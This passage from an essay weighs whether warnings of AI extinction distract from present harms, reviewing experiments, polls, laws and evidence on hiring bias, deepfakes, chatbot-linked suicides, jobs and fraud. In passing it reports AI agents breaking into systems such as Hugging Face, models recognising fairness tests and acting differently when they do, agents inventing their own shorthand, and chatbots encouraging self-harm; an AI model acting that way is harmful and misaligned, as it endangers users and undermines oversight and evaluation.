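It is harder to say whether the money came at the expense of people AI harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats a charge that rich countries' concern with extinction draws capital into the digital economy, "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". More investment spreads AI and its harms faster, but it can also pay for work on those harms, and the total invested alone does not show which effect is larger.

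Technology executives are prominent in policy debates. Swoboda and colleagues reply that rich industries have always influenced politicians, and that tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play down risks. They also doubt that companies steer discussion towards the future. They note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive contracts to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. Both examples are weak, because Pichai was responding to a scandal he could not ignore, and a company can silence its staff about every danger while its leaders talk in public about remote ones.

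The argument also assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Richards and colleagues defend a similar claim, saying that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Their own worry was that AI would draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. But attention to extinction could equally replace attention to an unrelated subject, such as football, or could make people curious about AI's other dangers.

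A person can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but a parliamentary committee that spends its only free afternoon on superintelligence has no time left for wrongful arrests. Experiments on readers therefore cannot show whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms in parliaments, foundations and newsrooms.

### Experiments on readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence about individuals. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

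The researchers divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening text, on either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

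The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. If the distraction argument were right about individuals, ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen. The table shows how these ratings differed from those of the group that read nothing. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would probably look significant by luck alone.

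| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

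Six of the seven ratings rose, though only one rise was significant. The seventh, perceived impact in May, fell by an amount that narrowly missed significance, and this fall deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. The June experiment did not reproduce it. Judging from the unadjusted p-value, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. But the June experiment included no Britons, and each participant rated every statement about immediate harms instead of just one, so it was not an exact repeat. A large loss of concern therefore looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

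Sympathy for the existential scenarios does not explain the researchers' result. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomes the finding, complains that Hoes dismissed those scenarios as "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

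Showing people five headlines in one sitting cannot reveal the effects of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate everything highly, so they didn't have to prioritize. And the survey reminded them of bias and job losses by asking about them. Someone whose newspaper replaced its reports on biased software with reports on superintelligence would get no such reminder, and could forget about the software without deciding that it mattered less.

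### What the public cares about

Extinction looks weaker still when people have to choose between messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling, so even someone who found all four alarming had to choose between them.

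Messages about jobs did best and messages about children also did well, while messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was weakest "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method measures only relative appeal, so the weakest theme might still persuade many people. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could strongly affect the theme's average. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Participants also only had to say which messages they found compelling, which is easier than signing a petition or phoning a politician.

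Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and policy organisations and take the danger of extinction seriously. They suggest that campaigners use worries about jobs and children to build support for AI regulation, because frightening people with extinction has not produced a mass movement. If campaigners follow this advice, people who fear extinction will publicise present harms, which is the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction drew attention from those harms.

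Search data also suggest that people respond more strongly to present harms than to talk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a boy named Adam Raine.

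Few Americans consider any kind of AI risk the most important issue. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in October 2026 in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, report that about half a per cent of respondents to Gallup's polls name AI or advancing technology. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of these respondents are thinking of ordinary matters, such as a data centre near their home.

They explain this by distinguishing concern, which people express when pollsters ask about AI, from salience, which is how AI ranks against other issues. Concern is high. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Bull (2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans hold that view. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Jones (2026) reports that seven in ten oppose an AI data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who strongly oppose one. Saad (2026), in *More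 U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by seven percentage points in a year to 27 per cent.

The rise in worry about jobs is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction has distracted the public. There may still be some distraction, since worry might have risen even faster without that talk. But if hardly anyone ranks AI as the top issue, there are few voters whom talk of extinction could distract from AI's other problems. A serious effect is more likely among the small number of people who decide what to fund, report and regulate.

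### Searches, grants and summits

Swoboda and colleagues rely on evidence from 2023 that interest in present harms grew or held steady after the risk of extinction from AI became news that spring. The evidence covers government policy, internet searches, social media, funding and a comparison with environmentalism.

Google searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias both increased after the spring. A statistical analysis that accounted for general interest in AI found mostly weak links between searches for existential risk and searches for present harms. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright fell by the same amount, which fits the distraction argument, but people look up copyright for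 many reasons besides AI. The analysis also could not account for everything else in the news. Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan, all critics of the focus on extinction, gained Twitter followers faster during or after that spring.

*Big bang, low bar* reports that a week after *Nature*'s editorial, the *Washington Post* published a piece that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted people who compared belief in it to a religion.

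Donors continued to fund work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, almost four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms, but gave no timetable. Grants take months to arrange, so some of these decisions may predate the surge of attention to extinction, and nobody knows what the groups would have received without it. Many donors to existential-risk research, such as Open Philanthropy, chose that cause because of its possible scale and might not have funded work on bias instead.

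The comparison with environmentalism does little to show whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. Climate change gets more attention than air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Exposure to dirty air has fallen in richer countries and stayed about the same in poorer ones, but either trend could have occurred whether or not climate change distracted people from air pollution.

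Critics have a better case when they point to governments. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The British organisers argued that national laws and existing international bodies could handle bias and misinformation better than the summit could. That division of labour is sensible if those laws and bodies do address these problems, but a government can also use it as an excuse to neglect them.

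Extinction soon lost its prominence at these summits. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the programme included work, culture and AI in the public interest. India's meeting a year later was called the AI Impact Summit. But less discussion of extinction does not necessarily lead to more attention for people harmed by biased software. The best-publicised announcement at the French summit was President Macron's, of €109 billion of investment in AI.

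Britain is a clear example of a trade-off within an institution. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. Its new remit also included fraud and child sexual abuse, so it did not abandon present harms altogether, but researchers who might have tested for discrimination now had official instructions to concentrate on other risks.

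*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The Lords did not rule out catastrophe, however, and were concerned about the lack of early-warning signs.

### Which harms the laws address

California's decisions on AI bills in September 2024 were a direct test of whether talk of extinction had led lawmakers to favour laws against catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but he vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest models. He feared that it would burden the state's AI companies and objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive.

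The table sorts some of the best-known American and European measures of 2024 and 2025 by the harm they mainly address.

| Measure | Year | Main harm addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | 2024 | Unauthorised imitation of people's voices |
| California's deepfake bills | 2024 | Deepfakes and other fake content |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 2024 | Catastrophic risks |
| European Union's AI Act | 2024 | Present harms, such as discrimination, and systemic risks from the most capable models |
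| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | 2025 | Intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes |
| California's SB 53 | 2025 | Catastrophic risks |
| California's SB 243 | 2025 | Harm from companion chatbots, especially to children |

Many AI laws address present harms. California enacted SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models, and SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, within about two weeks of each other, so a legislature can deal with both kinds of risk in one session. A list of laws cannot show how much time legislators spent on each or how well the laws work, but it does contradict the claim that politicians legislate mainly for hypothetical machines.

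Opposition to AI regulation of any kind has arguably been a bigger obstacle to addressing present harms than talk of extinction has. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 because he thought it held back innovation. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that several political action committees have formed to help elect American legislators who want to avoid regulating AI. Electing them would be a setback both for people who worry about extinction and for people who worry about discrimination.

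### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the summer's break-ins by AI agents produced only a few headlines, "orders of magnitude" less attention than Coxon received.

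They do not think anyone coordinated the response. Hacking is in the news every day, and this attack did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction is frightening and easy to picture. AI safety researchers were frustrated that almost no one had noticed the break-ins, so they were eager to talk to journalists once Coxon gave them a story. The public also learned that many executives who thought AI might well cause a disaster were racing to build superintelligence anyway.

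The episode is good evidence that a prediction of extinction attracts more attention than a real computer attack, but poor evidence that it takes attention away from such attacks. The best-known break-ins became public in July and August and had already received little coverage before Coxon resigned, so he cannot have caused the lack of coverage.

Coxon's warning may have revived attention to present harms. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) follows it with an account of the attack on Hugging Face and of the agents that took over a German website. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon called events like the Hugging Face attack "warning shots". He also told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction but could break into systems and do a lot of damage to infrastructure.

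However, attacks by AI agents fit into a story about losing control of AI. A reporter covering Coxon has much less reason to mention wrongful arrests or discrimination in housing. A better test would count articles about those harms before and after his resignation and compare the change with other years. The effect on voters seems to have been limited. Seven weeks later, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

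### Whether companies gain from alarm

Many people suspect that such warnings are marketing, so Coxon insisted that his was "not a marketing stunt". Critics allege several motives. A warning that a product might end the world can also advertise how powerful it is. It can help a company achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance through a licence that small competitors cannot afford. A company that gets journalists to ask about superintelligence may also face fewer questions about the product it sells today.

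In Scientific American, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna complained more broadly that much of the research from company laboratories is irreproducible and "full of hype". One of their examples was a 155-page paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. That is good evidence that companies exaggerate what their systems can do, but they can do so without mentioning extinction.

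OpenAI's conduct gives the suspicion some support. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the statement on extinction in 2023, but the company opposed SB 1047 a year later. A company that wanted a reputation for caution without binding rules would do the same. But opposition to the bill counts against the theory of regulatory capture, because SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have burdened the largest companies and spared most of their smaller rivals. Anthropic, which warns of extinction more often than most of its competitors, endorsed SB 53 in 2025, although that law also applies mainly to large developers.

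OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training in 2026 is also some evidence against the critics' view, because the company lost money and time by pausing. It is not conclusive, since a company whose agents have just attacked another business may pause to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits.

Money explains Coxon's behaviour even less well. Anthropic employees must stay six months before they receive their shares, and he left after four. He also claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down in public the fears they express in private. If the fear were sales talk, they would have reason to do the reverse. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. That admission might impress an investor who thinks superintelligence is near, but it seems unlikely to attract customers.

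### Sincere but wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the people who warn of extinction are sincere but mistaken, and that their warnings make AI less safe. They think others have wrongly assumed that the warnings must be either correct or dishonest. They agree that governments spend far too little on defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, and they understand why people who see this neglect want to raise the alarm, but they doubt that stronger warnings lead to better policy.

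This view fits Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply better than the idea of a publicity campaign does. But a researcher can be both sincere and self-interested. If she believes that her company must build superintelligence before a less careful rival, her high salary also gives her a reason not to question that belief.

AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects several of Narayanan and Kapoor's main claims, including the idea that policymakers can separate out "speculative risk" and give it low priority. Evidence about the motives of people who warn of extinction cannot settle that dispute, because whether a warning is correct doesn't depend on whether the person giving it is sincere.

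The history of the AI companies is the best support for the claim that warnings about extinction backfire. Bostrom's warning about superintelligence helped inspire a company that now hopes to build it. Coxon says his former colleagues at Anthropic understand the danger but keep competing to develop AI because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. If he is right, fear of extinction has sped up the development of the systems that people fear, even if readers of the warnings still worry about deepfakes as much as before.

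## The evidence on harms that AI already causes

Critics can argue that governments should deal with present harms first without claiming that talk of existential risk distracts from them. They need to show how many people AI harms now, how badly, and that these harms would not have happened without it. The last is often the hardest to show. A forged photograph would not exist without the software that produced it, but a scammer who uses a chatbot to write messages might have defrauded the same people with messages he wrote himself.

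### Discrimination in hiring and lending

Economists test recruiters for discrimination by sending out pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In one American experiment, Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. The callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with distinctively white names than for those with distinctively black names.

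*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 language models the same kind of test. Each model played a hiring manager and answered yes or no to each candidate in 24,024 pairs, using real job advertisements. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, slightly larger than the human recruiters' gap.

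None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most of the later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, though the older generation is a single model. They consider a preference in either direction unfair.

A second audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found even less. It sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. None of its 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models rated black names about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, which could be chance. The audit could not exclude a small penalty when models ranked applicants for loans or triage.

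Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models recognised their tests. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equally, and when asked what such a request was for, they usually called it a fairness test. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and the models then volunteered that explanation only 2 per cent of the time. In these disguised tests, being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places out of four, at least as much as race raised or lowered any group's ranking.

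Other conditions can still bring out bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes tests of six models that anyone can download, including Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. Job advertisements that stressed assertive qualities lowered the models' scores for women, and those with coded exclusionary language sharply lowered scores for non-white candidates. The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's race or sex. An employer could remove such a label, and a test that relies on names alone would miss its effect.

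These experiments change only one detail, so they identify causes better than any other evidence on present harms. But the applicants are invented, so nobody lost a job. Real applicants have sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for many large companies. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age, but the court has not yet decided whether the claims are true.

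Swapping names also can't detect every kind of unfairness. Gao and colleagues cite credit research in which machine learning predicted repayment more accurately but widened disparities between racial groups. A lender's model can do this without seeing a name, because incomes and credit histories differ between groups.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

From 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. It demanded back whole years of payments, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Families lost their savings and homes. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

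A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, "Unprecedented Injustice", that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the following month. The committee questioned ministers and civil servants under oath, which makes its account more reliable than newspaper reports.

The affair first involved AI in 2013, when the tax authority began using a self-learning model to give each application a risk score. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which it called unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

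The model was only one of several causes, and the injustice began eight years before the model came into use. In one of the best-known cases, officials became suspicious of a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of around 300 families who used it, without using a computer to select them. The ruinous repayments came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. The committee did not work out how many victims the model had selected.

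The model helped officials decide which families to examine, and it made them more likely to examine foreign parents. With a fairer law and officials who listened to parents, the same score would have led to little more than an unnecessary check, so it is wrong to say that an algorithm ruined 40,000 families. The affair supports critics who think the danger of AI lies in the institutions that use it.

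### Sexual images made without consent

Here the cause is much clearer, since a generated image is itself the harm or a large part of it, but counting is difficult. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it taken down, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic depictions of such abuse (*AI CSAM Report 2026*, 2026).

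Reports of how fast the problem is growing differ widely. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) gives an increase of 14 per cent in a year. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* counts reports to the charity instead of single images, and one report can cover many images. Fortune's figure covers only videos, which rose about 260-fold, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 a year later. If the 8,029 items include those videos, as the wording suggests, videos made up over 40 per cent of the total, and the number of still images the charity found must have fallen by about a third.

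The charity can count only the material that it finds and recognises as AI-generated. Its analysts apply that label if, for example, an image contains obvious errors or the victim says that it is fake. As the software improves and these errors disappear, analysts will mistake more generated images for photographs. AI material was still a small share of everything reported to the charity in 2025, but the charity found more of it in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

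CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) describes a British service through which children can ask for sexual images of themselves to be removed. In the first six months of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. The figure is small, but it includes only reports from children who knew about the image and were willing to ask for help.

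The Grok affair showed how quickly one product can multiply the harm. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

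The second estimate rests on only about 100 images in the sample, but even a large error would leave thousands of images. A bigger problem is that the group did not see the users' requests, so it could not tell a doctored photograph of a real woman from a picture of somebody who does not exist. The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of images made without consent, nor of victims, since one woman may appear in many pictures.

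Grok almost certainly made fake nude photographs easier to create and spread. People could already make them, but they needed skill or a specialised app and still had to find an audience. X first restricted the image-editing feature to paying customers and then, in mid-January, said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The company changed the feature within two weeks, which suggests that it could also have done so before the launch.

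### Chatbots and mental health

The evidence that chatbots have contributed to suicides comes mostly from lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it. In an earlier case, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer sued Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, over his death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide what caused it.

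Unlike statistics, these cases let anyone judge whether a particular reply was dangerous, because the families have the conversations, often thousands of messages long. But a lawsuit presents only the messages that one side selected. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists further cases in which families or users allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or failed to intervene before a suicide, and he presents these claims as allegations.

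A suicide that follows long conversations with a chatbot was also not necessarily caused by them. About 9 people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and at that rate about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of those people would have talked to it about their despair. The transcripts can show that a chatbot behaved badly, but not what would have happened to the person without it.

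OpenAI's figures suggest how many people might be at risk. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI used software to classify the conversations. Such rare events are difficult to detect accurately, and outsiders cannot check the results.

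These figures are counts of people in distress, though newspapers sometimes present them as counts of people harmed. About one in twenty American adults has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, and some will tell a chatbot. With numbers this large, small changes in a model's replies could help or harm very many people. OpenAI reported that an updated model gave the desired kind of reply in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version.

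Research on AI companionship suggests how harm might come about. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a test of 368 prompts on four models from different developers. The models encouraged companionship more often than they kept a distance from the user. They encouraged it by, for instance, acting human or agreeing with the user when they should not have. A separate study of over 35,000 excerpts from conversations with the companion app Replika found six kinds of harm, including verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. But users had posted these excerpts in an online community, and people are more likely to post a disturbing conversation than a dull one.

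To measure how chatbots affect the risk of suicide, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and do not confide in them. Chatbots may also have saved some lives, which would not appear in lawsuits.

### Jobs for young workers

Payroll records cover far more people than lawsuits do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published by Stanford economists in August 2025, used data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare workers by age and by how much of their occupation's work AI could do. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updated the study a year later. Employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 19 per cent behind that of their peers in less exposed ones, up from 13 per cent in the first version.

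The 19 per cent gap compares young workers' employment in exposed occupations with that in less exposed ones, so it is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs to AI. If employment grew from 100 to 110 in the less exposed occupations and fell from 100 to 89 in the exposed ones, the gap would be 19 per cent, but the exposed occupations would have lost only 11 jobs in 100. The update's title also states that there has been no widespread displacement. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, employment among older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew.

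AI could explain that pattern. A language model can do many of the tasks that companies give to beginners, such as simple programming or routine customer service, but is less able to replace judgement built up over years. But Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose steeply from March 2022. Companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic, especially in technology, could also have responded by taking on fewer graduates.

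Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to exclude such causes by comparing workers within the same company. If high interest rates made a bank cut all its hiring by a tenth, the comparison would be unaffected, but it would be affected if the bank saved money mainly by not hiring junior programmers. The method therefore weakens the rival explanation without ruling it out. The timing also gives some reason to doubt that AI is the cause. SIEPR notes that other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain that began in 2022, but ChatGPT was not released until 30 November of that year.

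Other studies found no effect. In October 2025 researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution reported that the mix of occupations in the American economy had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT appeared. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects larger than about 2 per cent on pay or hours. These results could be consistent with the Stanford study, because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce and a study of people who already have jobs can miss people who were not hired.

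AI is a plausible cause of the gap, and more plausible now than in 2025, because the gap has kept growing since interest rates stopped rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) include a dashboard that tracks the gap monthly. If the gap closed as interest rates fell while AI use kept spreading, the interest-rate explanation would become much more plausible.

### Fraud and impersonation

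The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims of online crime, counted AI-related cases separately for 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a total of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. Of these, 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses involved AI, or 2.2 per cent of complaints and 4.3 per cent of losses. The share varied with the type of fraud:

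| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false friendship | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
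| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment scams account for most of the money lost to AI-related fraud. Criminals use chatbots to conduct thousands of slightly different conversations at once, and they make fake videos of celebrities recommending a scheme. Atherton's list includes an elderly person in Ontario who lost nearly $1 million to a scam that used a deepfake of the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney. Americans reported losing only a little over $5 million to the widely publicized calls that use the cloned voice of a relative in distress.

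The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. The gap partly reflects the unusually large share of investment scams among AI-related cases, since these scams cause large losses with or without AI. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss was about $145,000 with AI and $119,000 overall.

The FBI thinks the AI figures are too low because many victims do not realise that AI was involved. It cites total investment losses of more than $8 billion as evidence. This is weak support, since total losses would also far exceed AI-related losses if most fraudsters did not use AI. But the FBI's explanation is surely right, because a victim cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote a fluent message. Many victims also never complain to the FBI at all.

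The figure could also overstate the losses AI caused. Some complaints may mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a fictitious AI trading program. In others, the criminal may have used AI but would have succeeded without it. Suppose AI played a part in 20 per cent of losses, and a fifth of that money would have been safe without it. AI would then be responsible for 4 per cent of losses, which is close to the official share, but for different reasons.

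Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. Even if all the recorded AI-related losses were new, they would explain only about a fifth of that rise. The official figures show that fraud with AI is common and costly, but not that AI is the main reason fraud is growing.

### What the incident databases count

Campaigners and journalists often cite two collections of cases to show that harm from AI is increasing. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, accepts reports from anyone, usually in the form of news articles, and human editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved in causing or nearly causing harm. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and sort news reports in many languages.

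The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both show steep increases in recorded incidents. Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents in the database for 2025, compared with 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The database's incident numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The OECD's monitor recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, and its total stood at about 18,100 in early October.

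That larger total, 18,100, includes "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't, so it isn't a count of the times AI has hurt someone. The monitor's software writes a reason for each label. On the OECD page, for example, an article on possible misuse of AI for espionage and cyberattacks is labelled a hazard because it reports no actual harm. Another entry concerns a company's study of AI agents that developed their own shorthand in a simulation.

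A count of news stories also rises when journalists become more interested, when more people use AI or when editors work harder. Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, acknowledges the effect of editors' work. Between May and July 2026, he and his colleagues added 148 incidents. At least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, where he had searched for earlier cases after seeing reports about its election. Some of the added incidents were years old, such as the 2021 arrest of Kimberlee Williams after Maryland police allegedly relied on a facial-recognition match. The database also leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

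The number of users also matters. Incidents in the database rose by 55 per cent from 2024 to 2025, but ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled between February and October 2025 alone, so the risk to each user could have fallen even as incidents rose. The OECD notes that incidents have declined as a share of all news about AI, though that could be because newspapers are publishing more about other AI topics, such as company profits.

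Stanford HAI and McKinsey avoided some of these problems by surveying businesses directly. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 per cent of them reported an AI incident. Among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The problem seems to be growing in a small group of companies rather than across businesses generally, although managers may not know about every incident or may prefer not to mention it.

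The databases are most useful as catalogues. A hospital planning to buy a surgical navigation system can look up the case of a patient who allegedly had a stroke after surgeons used one. A regulator can see which failures recur. The databases now also include breaches by AI agents. Neither database records how many people used a system without coming to harm, which researchers need to know to work out rates and trends.

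### Harms that leave few records

Harm from surveillance often goes unrecorded as an incident because it has no specific date, no known victim and nobody to report it. A wrongful arrest such as Williams's is documented in police and court files, but a person whom cameras identify at a demonstration may never find out. Others may stay at home because they expect the cameras, which is a real loss of freedom but not an event that a newspaper can report.

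Job applicants are in a similar position if they don't know that software rejected them. One lawsuit alleges that Eightfold AI, which makes hiring tools, secretly scored applicants for employers. If the allegation is true, most of those applicants could not have complained at the time.

The people who prepare data for AI systems are also easy to overlook. In January 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter for such material. Some described lasting distress. Low pay and disturbing work are ongoing conditions, so they do not fit a list of incidents, and contractors often require workers to keep their work secret. Interviews by journalists and researchers can establish that these harms exist, but not how many people they affect.

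Because of these gaps, databases overrepresent harms that are sudden, public and easy to illustrate, and underrepresent harms to people who have little power or little idea what happened to them. The recorded total could therefore be far too low even if many entries are exaggerated.

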